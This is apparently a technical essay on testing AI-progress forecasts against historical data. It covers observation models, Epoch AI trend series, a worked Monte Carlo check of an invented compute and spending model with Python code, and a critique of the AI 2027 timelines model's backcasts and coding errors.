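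Near-term values are the only one of the four kinds of observable that hindsight cannot bias. They also arrive quickly. Commenters on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) compared new results with the curves in *AI 2027* within months of its publication.

### Simulating the measurements

All four methods produce exact values, while published data contain errors and gaps. An observation model adds errors and gaps to the simulated values so that the tester can compare them fairly with the published data. Even a quite crude observation model can prevent the worst mistakes.

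For training compute, the usual form is a lognormal error:

ln(recorded compute) = ln(true compute) + error

The error follows a bell curve centered on 0, and the tester must choose its standard deviation. Epoch AI gives an 80% interval of 990 to 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100's peak speed, depending on the number format, and assumes that training achieves 20% to 60% of the peak. If the second range is also an 80% interval and the two quantities are independent, the standard deviation is about 0.5. Four out of five recorded values would then be within a factor of 1.9 of the true value.

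Errors of this size matter less for growth rates. If two estimates four years apart have independent errors, a true growth rate of 5× a year will typically come out between 4.2× and 6×. An error that affects both estimates equally cancels out.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried uncertainty about human task times through to the final results. A systematic error as large as the variation between people changed the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Growth rates are therefore safer test statistics than levels.

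Many charts show only the systems that set a record, which creates a separate problem of selection. Suppose five systems have the same true value and each measurement has an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest measurement will typically be about 1.8 times the true value. With ten systems, it will be about 2.2 times. Doubling the number of releases from five to ten therefore typically raises the record by about a fifth, even if the systems are no better.

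To allow for this, the tester simulates several systems a year, adds the errors and then applies the rule the publisher used. Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways, including one that kept only record-setters and another that kept each company's main numbered releases, and its conclusions held in all four. Systems can also be missing because METR has limited capacity. Before the November update, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the systems without a time horizon. With the older tasks, the tester should record any simulated horizon above 16 hours as "more than 16".

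Benchmark scores need a third adjustment because they cannot go below 0% or above 100%. A model in which a score rises by 20 percentage points a year will eventually produce impossible data. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use an S-shaped curve instead:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. An AI scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with equal difficulty but different slopes. When capability rises from 140 to 145, the expected score rises from 25% to 48% on ARC-AGI and from 39% to 49% on WeirdML.

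The scatter around the curve should shrink near the ends of the scale. Epoch AI uses a beta distribution, which produces only values between 0 and 1, with this standard deviation:

standard deviation = 2 × σ × √(expected score × (1 − expected score))

Here σ is the standard deviation at an expected score of 50%. If σ is 10 percentage points, the standard deviation falls to 4.4 points at an expected score of 95%. Multiple-choice tests also need a floor above zero, since guessing among four options gives an average score of 25%.

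### The historical series

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, has current growth rates for most of the quantities in these models. Epoch AI's *Publications* adds estimates of what AI companies spend on computing. No comparable dashboard exists for algorithmic efficiency, which researchers have to infer by comparing gains in ability with gains in compute.

| Series | Latest value | Span | Main weakness | Source |
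|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5× a year | Since 2020 | Developers now publish fewer details | Epoch AI |
| Cost of the largest run | 3.5× a year | 2020s | Depends on how the estimate charges for hardware | Epoch AI |
| Hardware price-performance | 1.49× a year | Since 2023 | Moves in jumps as new chips arrive | Epoch AI |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.8× to 5.3× a year (2025) | Varies by study | Nobody measures it directly | Epoch AI |
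| 50% time horizon | About a work week, doubling every 3.6 months | Since 2019 | The set of tasks has changed | Faisal |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 14 points a year since September 2024 | Since 2022 | Units are arbitrary | Epoch AI |
| Company revenue | About 3× a year (2025) | Recent years | Only loosely tied to training | Epoch AI |
| Company compute spending | Anthropic 4× a year, OpenAI 3× | Anthropic since 2023 | Not limited to training | Epoch AI |

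Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4× to 6× a year for growth in training compute. As of July 2026, its key findings list Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, but companies need not disclose their largest runs. The choice of years can matter a lot in a short series. Price-performance, for example, was nearly flat through mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

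Anthropic's compute spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Extending that growth very far would be unwise, because the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows by only about 2.5× a year. Epoch AI points out that leading companies can grow faster than the total only until they hold a large share of it.

The time horizon has the most complicated weaknesses. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR could not get valid human times for 29% of its 228 older tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. They also find that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was in that 2-to-30-minute range and GPT-5's was well past it, so some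 of the rapid growth between them may come from the tasks.

The 80% horizon is less certain than the 50% one. METR (2026) found that fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 35% and raises their 80% horizons by up to 100%. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* concludes that the published 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because METR's method ignores how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Because analysts disagree even about the direction of the error, a tester should not fail a model for missing an 80% horizon by a factor of two.

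Time horizons may be very different on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that 80% horizons estimated from the ECI were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A forecast of job automation could therefore match METR's series closely and still be far off.

The ECI avoids task lengths but has no natural unit. Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Epoch AI says that old values can shift when new results come in, and that developers may choose which scores to report. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that no existing measure of AI has units that represent equal gains in ability. If so, even a change in the slope of the ECI is hard to interpret.

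On November 4, 2026, Epoch AI moved the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to a Bayesian model, which gives better-justified uncertainty estimates. The published 90% intervals can set the measurement error in an observation model. The two systems that fix the scale have no interval, because every other system's uncertainty is relative to them.

### Inputs that came from the same series

A model's agreement with past data is weak evidence for the model if the forecaster used that data to set its inputs. Lifland and Jurkovic considered METR's trends when they chose a doubling time, so a backcast over the same years would largely reproduce their own inputs.

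The circularity can be harder to spot. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, Epoch AI assumes that investment in the largest training run grows about threefold a year. According to a footnote, Epoch AI calculated this figure from the trends in compute, price-performance and run length, not from cost data, so that the median forecast would continue the historical trend in compute. Multiplying the growth rates of investment, price-performance and run length will therefore give the compute trend, and it would be a mistake to count that as a success.

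Two series can also share data. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At 14 points a year, that means a doubling every 4.3 months, the same as METR's estimate for the years since 2023. But the conversion rate came from comparing the ECI with METR's horizons, so the match isn't independent confirmation.

A better test uses a quantity that wasn't used to set the inputs. Epoch AI used electricity. It added up the compute for all the training runs in its forecast, converted the total into chips and then into power, and found the demand for 2030 unreasonably high. It then cut the assumed cost of the largest cluster in 2030 by about a third in the median scenario, to $200 billion, and by about half in the aggressive one, to $1 trillion. The revised median scenario required about 50 gigawatts for training, compared with an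 expected total of around 100 gigawatts for all AI.

Forecasters can make such tests easier by listing the data behind each input when they publish a model. The tester can then choose series not on the list, or measurements made after the forecaster fixed the inputs. A quick comparison with a listed series is still worthwhile, because if a model cannot reproduce the data its inputs came from, the fault probably lies in its equations or in the way the inputs combine.

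## A worked check of assumptions about compute and spending

This section works through a full check of an invented model with three inputs. The model's numbers are illustrative, though most are close to measured values. It projects the cost of the largest AI training run and the growth in the compute used, starting from a run that costs $1 billion at the end of 2026.

The inputs are yearly growth rates in log10 units, also called orders of magnitude. Growth of 0.40 means the quantity grows by a factor of 10^0.40, or about 2.5, every year. Normal(0.40, 0.20) is a bell curve centered on 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.20.

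| Input | Prior on yearly growth | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | Normal(0.40, 0.20) | 2.5× | 1.2× to 5.4× |
| Price-performance | Normal(0.13, 0.05) | 1.35× | 1.1× to 1.6× |
| Run length | Normal(0.05, 0.05) | 1.12× | 0.93× to 1.36× |

The program draws the three inputs independently. The table doesn't specify whether a growth rate stays constant throughout a simulated history. The first version of this model keeps each growth rate constant, as the stripped-down coder model did with its doubling time.

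"Cost" also needs a definition. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimate it in several ways, including amortized cost (the value the hardware loses during the run, plus electricity) and the purchase price of the whole cluster. For GPT-4, they put the amortized cost at about $40 million and the purchase price at about $800 million. The starting value of $1 billion is an amortized cost and matches their trend extended to the start of 2027. It may be somewhat high, because the most expensive run as of July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Poleg's chart in *The price of the frontier*. That chart uses Epoch AI's estimates, which cover only some AI systems.

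The accounting identity for compute requires the purchase cost, but this model uses one growth rate for both purchase cost and amortized cost. This simplification is tolerable because Cottier and colleagues found that amortized cost has grown 2.4× a year since 2016 and purchase cost 2.5×.

### Compute growth

In log10 units, the growth of compute is the sum of the three inputs:

- mean = 0.40 + 0.13 + 0.05 = 0.58
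- standard deviation = √(0.20² + 0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.212

The median growth rate is therefore 3.8× a year, with a 90% range of 1.7× to 8.5×. Epoch AI measured growth of 4.4× a year since 2010 and 5× a year since 2020. About 38% of draws reach the first rate and 29% reach the second, so both rates are near the middle of the distribution and the model passes the check.

The pass is weaker evidence than it looks because spending contributes 89% of the variance, so the other two inputs could be badly wrong without much effect on the result. One of them, run length, doesn't fit the past. Fewer than 3% of its draws reach the measured growth of 1.4× a year (Epoch AI's 90% interval is 1.3× to 1.5×).

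A low value may still be right for the future. Developers who train for too long lose out to those who start later with better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI calculates that, for this reason, runs should not last more than about nine months, and that the trend toward longer runs will reach that limit around May 2027. The input is therefore defensible as a forecast even though it is wrong about the past, and a test of total compute growth does not reveal this.

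Adding a factor for run length might also count it twice. In Epoch AI's figures, growth of 3.5× in cost and 1.49× in price-performance already multiplies to 5.2×, close to the measured growth in compute. Including another 1.4× for run length would raise that to 7.3×. A forecaster who means amortized cost by "spending" should leave run length out. The median then falls to 3.4× a year, 21% of draws are at 5× or more, and the model still passes the check.

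### The backcast to 2016

Only the spending input and the starting value affect the backcast of cost. One billion is 10⁹, so ten years earlier:

log10(cost in 2016) = 9 − 10 × yearly spending growth

The median cost for the largest run of 2016 is 10⁵, or $100,000. The standard deviation is 10 × 0.20 = 2.0 powers of ten, or a factor of 100. The 90% range runs from $51 to $195,000,000. The low end comes from growth of 5.4× a year, which implies a very small starting cost, and the high end from growth of 1.2×. In about 2% of draws, spending shrinks every year, so the largest run of 2016 costs more than the largest run of 2026.

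The recorded figure is also an estimate. In Poleg's chart, the most expensive run a decade ago cost under $1 million. A rough calculation for a single system gives a similar answer. Epoch AI lists NASv3, which Google Brain published in November 2016, among the largest runs of its time and reports that it used 800 GPUs. Cottier and colleagues give prices of $3,700 for Nvidia's K80 in 2016 and about $5,700 for the newer P100. If NASv3 used one of these, the cluster would have cost $6 million to $9 million to buy, including servers and networking. Cottier and colleagues also estimate that hardware loses value at about 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. Over 33 days, the median length of the runs in their data, the loss would be $170,000 to $250,000.

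If the record is $200,000, about 44% of draws are at least that high, so the tail probability is unremarkable. The median also differs from the record by only a factor of two. A tester who checked only these two results would pass the model again.

The model fails the check on whether its draws are possible. In 31% of draws, the world's largest training run costs less than $10,000, which is below the price of two P100s. In another 16%, it costs more than $10 million, which is above the price of NASv3's entire cluster. Costs did reach that level soon afterward. According to AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends*, AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 Go program, probably cost about $10 million, including the experiments before the final run. But for 2016, $195 million is far too high and $51 is absurdly low.

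Measurement error is too small to account for the spread in the simulated costs. For systems trained on GPUs, Cottier and colleagues put the 90% range for a single amortized cost at 0.3 to 4 times the estimate. Adding errors of that size to the simulated costs raises their standard deviation only from 2.00 to 2.03.

The model needs revising, even though the forecaster might reasonably object that the prior expresses doubt about the next ten years and that they know roughly what training cost in 2016. If one growth rate applies to both decades, the record rules out much of the prior, and the forecaster should condition the inputs on it. If the growth rate can change, a draw that keeps the same rate until 2036 doesn't represent what the forecaster believes.

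### Ten years forward

To run the same equation forward, we replace the minus sign with a plus. The median cost of the largest run at the end of 2036 is then $10 trillion, with a 90% range from $5 billion to $20 quadrillion.

There are no data for 2036 to check the draws against, but a training run cannot cost more than total world output. World output was about $118 trillion in 2025 and will be about $126 trillion in 2026, according to the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026). A ceiling of $120 trillion rules out 29.5% of the draws as impossible.

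The IMF projects that the world economy will grow to $158 trillion in 2031, and growth at the same pace would bring it to about $200 trillion in 2036. That lowers the share to 26%, which still clearly fails the check.

The ceiling is also loose, because it compares world output with a run's amortized cost rather than the purchase price of its hardware. GPT-4's cluster cost 20 times as much to buy as the run did. At that ratio, the median run of $10 trillion would need $200 trillion of hardware. The ratio would be lower for longer runs, since they use up more of the hardware's value, but few economists would expect even $20 trillion to be spent on hardware.

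Growth rates taken from real data can cause the same problem. AI Impacts calculated that the cost of the largest experiments was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. If the slower rate had continued from AlphaGo Zero's $10 million, the largest run of 2026 would have cost about $27 trillion.

### A rate that lasts or a rate redrawn every year

Suppose the program instead draws a new spending growth rate for each of the ten years, from the same prior. The share of impossible draws falls from 29.5% to 4.4%, even though the inputs in the table haven't changed.

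The difference comes from how the uncertainty adds up:

- one rate for all ten years: standard deviation of the total = 10 × 0.20 = 2.0
- a new rate every year: standard deviation of the total = √10 × 0.20 = 0.63

To pass $120 trillion, spending has to grow by an average of 3.2× a year. If the model draws one growth rate and uses it every year, a single draw about half a standard deviation above the mean is enough. If it draws a new rate each year, the average of ten draws has to be that high, which is less likely because slow years usually cancel some of the fast ones.

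Redrawing also fixes the backcast. The 90% range for 2016 shrinks to between $9,000 and $1.1 million, which includes the record and excludes nearly all the absurd values. A forecaster could therefore turn two failures into apparent passes by changing one line of code that most readers would never see.

The redrawn model's median cost for a single run in 2036 is still $10 trillion, whereas Epoch AI describes capital spending on all AI as approaching $1 trillion a year. The largest run costs more than $1 trillion in 69% of draws with a constant rate and in 94% with yearly redraws. The share rises because yearly redraws narrow the spread around a median that was already too high. Checking the draws against world output doesn't reveal this problem because it tests only the upper tail.

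The right version depends on what the forecaster meant by 0.20. It could describe uncertainty about the long-run average, which does not go away as the years pass, or variation in growth from one year to the next. People who give an interval for "yearly growth" rarely say which they mean, and many have probably not considered the difference.

Evidence from other technologies suggests that a realistic model needs some of each. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, ran hindcasts of the cost of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. They split the forecast error into a mistake about the average rate and an accumulation of yearly shocks. If the shocks are independent and the average comes from *m* years of data, the expected squared error after *T* years is proportional to:

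T + T²/m

The first term comes from the shocks and the second from the error in the estimated average. The two are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the data. In longer forecasts the second term is larger, so yearly redraws alone understate the uncertainty.

Farmer and Lafond also found good evidence that yearly changes are positively correlated, so a fast year tends to follow a fast year. This widens the spread further. The table shows the spending prior under four assumptions about persistence. In all four, the median is $10 trillion and the growth rate for any single year has a standard deviation of 0.20.

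| How growth persists | Standard deviation of ten-year total | 90% range for 2036 | Draws above $120 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rate for all ten years | 2.00 | $5 billion to $20 quadrillion | 29.5% |
| Half the variance lasts, half is new each year | 1.48 | $36 billion to $2.8 quadrillion | 23.3% |
| Each year has a correlation of 0.5 with the year before | 1.02 | $210 billion to $480 trillion | 14.5% |
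| A new rate every year | 0.63 | $0.9 trillion to $110 trillion | 4.4% |

The second row is much closer to the first than to the last because, even when only half the variance is lasting, that half accounts for most of the spread over ten years.

Some of the uncertainty about spending persists from year to year, because researchers disagree about the past average growth rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) put cost growth at about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year across 124 systems published from 2009 to 2022. Cottier and colleagues got 0.38 for the ten largest runs at each point since 2016, and 0.47 after leaving out systems trained on Google's own chips, whose cost is harder to estimate. Over ten years, the gap between 0.38 and 0.5 compounds to a factor of 16. Drawing a new rate every year would average out this unresolved disagreement.

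The width of the price-performance prior suggests that it represents uncertainty about the average rate of improvement rather than yearly variation. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also improve more erratically. Their fitted line implies that a technology improving by 0.13 orders of magnitude a year should vary by about 0.11 from year to year, whereas the prior's standard deviation is only 0.05.

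Persistence also affects the compute check, although that check concerns growth rates rather than levels. The measured 5× is an average over about six years. If the program redraws all three inputs every year, the simulated six-year averages have a 90% range of 2.7× to 5.3×, and only 8.5% of them reach 5×. The model still passes, but narrowly, whereas 5× looked ordinary when the simulated rate was constant.

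### The program

All the distributions here are bell curves, so a tester could work out every figure with a calculator, but simulating them is easier to adapt. This simulation needs only Python and NumPy.

```python
import numpy as np

rng = np.random.default_rng(1)
n, years = 10**6, 10
spend = rng.normal(0.40, 0.20, n)      # yearly growth, log10 units
price = rng.normal(0.13, 0.05, n)
length = rng.normal(0.05, 0.05, n)
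redrawn = rng.normal(0.40, 0.20, (n, years)).sum(axis=1)
pct = (5, 50, 95)

print("compute growth", 10 ** np.percentile(spend + price + length, pct))
for name, total in (("constant", years * spend), ("redrawn", redrawn)):
    print(name, "cost in 2016", 10 ** np.percentile(9 - total, pct))
    print(name, "cost in 2036", 10 ** np.percentile(9 + total, pct))
    print(name, "above world output", np.mean(9 + total > np.log10(120e12)))
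```

The program prints the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for each quantity, then the share of draws above $120 trillion. With a million draws, the ends of the widest ranges are accurate to about 1%.

The code sets persistence in the line that defines `redrawn` and in the expression `years * spend`. To reproduce the second row of the table, a reader can replace `redrawn` with the sum of a lasting part, `years * rng.normal(0.40, 0.141, n)`, and a yearly part, `rng.normal(0, 0.141, (n, years)).sum(axis=1)`. Each part has a standard deviation of 0.141 so that the two independent parts combine to give 0.20.

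For a model that will later be fitted to data, the statistics blog Khakieconomics recommends putting the simulation and the fitting in one program, with a switch that turns the data off. With separate programs, a modeler can change an assumption in one and forget to change it in the other, so the check tests a different model from the one being fitted.

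## Task lengths and benchmark scores in the AI 2027 timelines model

The AI 2027 timelines model is easier to check than most because its main quantity, the 80% time horizon, has measurements going back to 2020. Lifland and Jurkovic did not run the model backward before they published it in April 2025. A critic did so two months later and got strange results, largely because of a programming error that had also made the median forecast about nine months too early.

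### A curve that reaches infinity

The time-horizon method starts at 15 minutes, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months at the median. What happens next depends on a choice between three growth patterns, which the stripped-down coder model left out. Lifland put 45% on exponential growth, 45% on superexponential growth and 10% on growth that slows down. Jurkovic put 50%, 40% and 10% on them. In the superexponential branch each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the second takes 4.05 months and the third about 3.6. If T₀ is the length of the first doubling, then:

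time for *n* doublings = T₀ × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ approaches zero, so the total time cannot exceed T₀ ÷ 0.1, or ten times the length of the first doubling. With the median T₀ of 4.5 months, the limit is 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite around December 2028. Across the 80% interval for T₀, 2.5 to 9 months, the limit falls between 25 and 90 months after the start, or between April 2027 and September 2032.

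titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (June 2025), derived this limit and pointed out that it depends on neither the starting horizon nor the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. titotal is the pseudonym of a computational physicist who read the forecast's code as well as its text. The table shows how little the required horizon matters in the superexponential branch. It uses the median doubling time and leaves out the model's other adjustments.

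| Required time horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic's median) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland's median) | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,200 years (top of Lifland's interval) | 23 | 104 months | 41 months |

Jurkovic's and Lifland's estimates of the required task length differ by a factor of about 80. That difference shifts the forecast by more than two years if growth is exponential and by less than eight months if it is superexponential. The rate at which doubling times shrink matters far more. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, task length would reach infinity in 90 months, and at 15% it would do so in 30 months. Yet the April version used exactly 10% in every superexponential draw.

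A Reddit user, mambo-12345, tested the program by cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date for the superhuman coder was still mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035. Both results follow from the formula, because 15 nanoseconds is about 36 doublings below 15 minutes. With Jurkovic's requirement, those doublings add 13 years in the exponential branch but only 15 months in the superexponential one.

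The AI Futures Project replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that the test changes the AI's starting time horizon without adjusting the length of the first doubling to match. The forecasters think doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, so a much less capable AI should also start with much slower doublings. An AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would then need about 16 years for its first doubling, and the model would no longer produce the absurd forecast.

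This is a fair defense of the published forecast, which never varied the starting horizon. But the program didn't enforce the rule, so anyone who updated the starting horizon without updating the doubling time would have got a wrong answer. The rule also implies that horizons took longer to double in the past, when they were shorter.

### Running the curve back to GPT-3

Going backward, each doubling is longer than the one after it, and the formula becomes:

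months back = T₀ × (0.9⁻ⁿ − 1) ÷ 0.1

A 15-minute horizon is 450 times as long as a 2-second one, a difference of 8.8 doublings. At the median, those doublings take 69 months, so the model implies an 80% horizon of 2 seconds in about June 2019.

Kwa and colleagues give GPT-2, released in February 2019, a 50% horizon of 2 seconds. The 80% horizon did not reach 2 seconds until GPT-3, in May 2020. Since the model's 15 minutes is an 80% horizon, GPT-3 is the right comparison, and the curve is 11 months early in reaching 2 seconds. Using GPT-2 by mistake would give a gap of only four months and make the model seem to fit better than it does.

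The next table compares the median curves, before any speedup from AI research, with three early systems. The 80% horizon for GPT-4 is an estimate based on its 50% horizon of about 4 minutes, because Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons are 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons.

| System | Release | 80% horizon | Superexponential backcast | Exponential backcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 2 seconds | 4 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
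| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 8 seconds | 19 seconds | 3.5 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 40 to 60 seconds | 54 seconds | 22 seconds |

The superexponential curve, the more controversial of the two, stays within a factor of about 2.4 of every value, while the exponential curve is too low by a factor of 17 for GPT-3. The exponential curve was bound to miss the early years because its doubling time of 4.5 months is much shorter than the seven-month doubling time since 2019. titotal's best superexponential fit to METR's data had a first doubling of 4.6 months, with each later doubling 8.4% shorter than the one before, which is close to the values Lifland and Jurkovic chose by judgment. However, another curve with three inputs fitted equally well and gave a horizon of only a few months in 2030.

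Drawing the doubling time from its prior, instead of using the median, gives these 80% ranges for GPT-3:

- superexponential branch: 0.3 to 34 seconds, with 33% of draws below the measured 2 seconds
- exponential branch: 0.0001 to 10 seconds, with 74% of draws below it

Both ranges include the record, so neither branch fails on the tail probability. But the exponential branch passes with many implausible draws. About two-thirds of its draws give GPT-3 a horizon of less than one second, the length of the shortest tasks in METR's set. The AI Futures Project would not count this heavily against the model. It gives less weight to systems before GPT-3.5, because METR measured them with a separate set of very short tasks, and it thinks GPT-3's 80% horizon should really be about zero.

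### The speedup from AI research

The program does not use these plain curves directly. It measures progress in "2024-months", the amount of progress AI made in a month of 2024, and lets each real month deliver more of it as AI begins to help with research. A multiplier says how much faster algorithmic progress goes with AI's help. Algorithms account for half of all progress and computing power for the other half, so:

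overall speed = (multiplier + 1) ÷ 2

The multiplier starts at about 1.1. By the time the superhuman coder arrives, it has risen to a median of 5.5 in Jurkovic's version and 8.5 in Lifland's.

titotal ran this part backward as well, with Jurkovic's median inputs. The speed in 2022 came out at around 0.6, against about 1.1 at the start, and titotal calculated that research had become 66% faster in between (both speeds are rounded). That contradicts Jurkovic's own estimate, in the same document, that chatbots and coding assistants from 2022 to 2024 made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster than it would have been without them. A speed below 1 is also nonsensical if the multiplier compares research with AI to research without it, because it would mean that AI tools had been holding researchers back.

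titotal found that, under the equation in the code, the multiplier could be 1.0 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025 only if it ended at 1.17. In that case, even a superhuman coder would barely speed up research.

The AI Futures Project traced the problem to the way the program filled in values between the start and the end. Lifland had meant the amount above 1 to grow exponentially, but the code made the whole multiplier grow exponentially. If *x* is the share of the progress already made, the two versions are:

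- intended: multiplier = 1 + 0.1 × (7.5 ÷ 0.1)ˣ
- coded: multiplier = 1.1 × (8.5 ÷ 1.1)ˣ

| Share of the progress made | Intended | Coded |
|---|---|---|
| −50% (in the past) | 1.01 | 0.40 |
| 0% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 50% | 1.87 | 3.06 |
| 100% | 8.50 | 8.50 |

The values for 50% come from the example that Lifland and Jurkovic added to their forecast in December 2025, and the first row is calculated with the same formulas. The two versions have the same starting and final values, so checking only those could not have revealed the error. The halfway value of 3.06 is high but not obviously wrong, while the value of 0.40 for the past is impossible. Correcting the code moved the median date for the superhuman coder back by about nine months.

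The error also explains why titotal's backcasts of the time horizon looked worse than the plain curves. Slower research in the past means less growth between 2020 and 2025, so the program's curves started too high in 2020. This moved the superexponential curve, which was already slightly high, well away from METR's data. It improved the exponential curve, which had been far too low, but titotal still found only a loose match.

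With the corrected code, the multiplier stays between 1 and 1.1 throughout the past, and the results are close to the plain curves in the table above. The AI Futures Project reports the same reversal, with a much better superexponential fit and a worse exponential fit for the earliest systems. It attributes the good fit largely to luck, since nobody had tested it, and says a test before publication would have revealed the error.

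To check the corrected multiplier, the forecasters collected six people's estimates of how much past AI systems had sped up research. They did this before looking at the new backcast, which did not match the estimates exactly but was within their uncertainty. This is a weaker test than the one against METR's series, because the estimates are also judgments, and two of the six people were Lifland and Kokotajlo.

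The comparison also revealed a smaller mistake. Starting at 1.1 times the 2024 pace counted some of the speedup twice, because the multiplier was already between about 1.03 and 1.08 during 2024.

### Fitted dates and entered dates

Lifland gave more weight to the second method, which begins with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR on which AI systems and people both try to score as high as they can. On the five tasks that Lifland and Jurkovic used, the median person scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight, and the best AI system in early 2025 scored about 0.6. The forecasters considered the benchmark saturated at 1.5, which they thought was about what the best human would average.

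The AI 2027 timelines forecast fitted an S-shaped curve to the record benchmark scores to estimate when AI would reach a score of 1.5, but its simulation uses different dates.

| Source of the date | 80% interval for a score of 1.5 |
|---|---|
| Fitted curve, as titotal reads the graph | Early 2026 to early 2027 |
| Lifland's entry in the simulation | September 2025 to January 2031 |
| Jurkovic's entry in the simulation | August 2025 to November 2026 |

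titotal searched the code and found no function that used RE-Bench scores. Each forecaster had typed in a range. The document did list these ranges, which titotal missed at first and then acknowledged, but it was easy to come away thinking that the simulation used the fitted curve.

Adjusting a fit by judgment is reasonable, and Lifland had a good reason to widen the range, since the fitted interval reflected only uncertainty about the highest possible score. Jurkovic's range is harder to defend. The document's only reason for departing from the fit is that no new record had appeared in the first quarter of 2025, which suggests later dates, but Jurkovic's dates are earlier. According to titotal, Jurkovic's distribution peaks in the second half of 2025, outside the fitted interval.

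titotal also disagreed with Lifland and Jurkovic about how to fit the curve. An S-shaped curve needs a ceiling, which Lifland and Jurkovic sampled from a normal distribution with mean 2.0 and standard deviation 0.25. titotal instead estimated the ceiling from the data, and the resulting fit implied that AI had almost reached it. Lifland replied that this cannot be right, because METR's reference solutions score 1.0 and higher scores are clearly possible.

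Lifland is right to use that knowledge, since a few points from the lower part of an S-shaped curve provide very little information about its top. But the forecasters' claim that the ceiling hardly affects the date is true only for ceilings well above 1.5. With their prior, the ceiling is below 1.5 in about 2% of draws, and in those draws AI never saturates the benchmark.

Jurkovic's interval ended in November 2026, so if it was right, an AI system should by now have scored 1.5 on these tasks while costing no more than a human. Lifland's interval runs until 2031.

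The second method then restarts the time-horizon calculation from the date of saturation, with a new horizon and a new doubling time, so the growth rates before and after saturation can be compared. Lifland's range for the 80% horizon at saturation is 0.5 to 15 hours, with a median of 2.7 hours, and titotal puts Lifland's median wait for saturation at about 1.8 years. To grow from 15 minutes to 2.7 hours in that time, the horizon would have to double every 6.3 months. But Lifland's median doubling time after saturation is 3 months, so progress would suddenly become about twice as fast. titotal plotted the exponential version and found that it was far from METR's data.

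The AI Futures Project replied that the two horizons are measured differently. The second method compares AI with top experts, who finish tasks faster than the people METR hires, so its horizons should be multiplied by perhaps 5 to be comparable with METR's. That largely removes the jump, because reaching about 14 hours in 1.8 years requires the horizon to double every 3.7 months. The original document did not explain the difference, but the forecasters have since added a note. They agreed with titotal that the RE-Bench step had little purpose and said it was partly a result of time pressure.

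### The published graph and the simulated runs

The *AI 2027* scenario included a graph whose curve passed through METR's measurements and continued to the superhuman coder in March 2027. According to the caption, each doubling was 15% easier than the last, but the model used 10%. The graph left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 and showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes, although METR's figure was 15 minutes.

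After titotal questioned the curve, Lifland plotted simulated runs that reached the superhuman coder in March 2027, as the scenario does. The published curve was at the edge of these runs and rose faster during 2025 than nearly all of them. Lifland agreed that the curve did not represent the model. It was simplified, and separate code had drawn it to arrive at about the right date. The forecasters later found an error in that code too. The error made each doubling of the *logarithm* of the horizon 15% easier, instead of each doubling of the horizon.

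This mattered because people were using the graph to check the forecast. When OpenAI released new systems in the spring of 2025, Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, who wrote the scenario's final text, said the results were in line with the curve, though Kokotajlo added that it was much too early to tell. The model did not produce that curve, so results that match it are no evidence about the model.

The AI Futures Project argues that the mistake made its case look weaker than it was, because a typical run had shorter horizons in 2025 and the new systems would have exceeded them. This is probably right about the direction, but the forecasters concede that such results are better evidence of how fast horizons were doubling than of whether each doubling was taking less time.

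When two releases are only months apart, the doubling time calculated from them depends heavily on the starting date. GPT-5, released on August 7, 2025, has an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. Counting from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, the doubling time is 7 months. The forecasters also count from the timelines model's publication on April 1 and get about 4 months. However, they use a gap of 3.2 months, when the actual gap is 4.2 months, so the doubling time should be 5.3 months. Both 4 and 5.3 months are inside the 80% interval for the doubling time.

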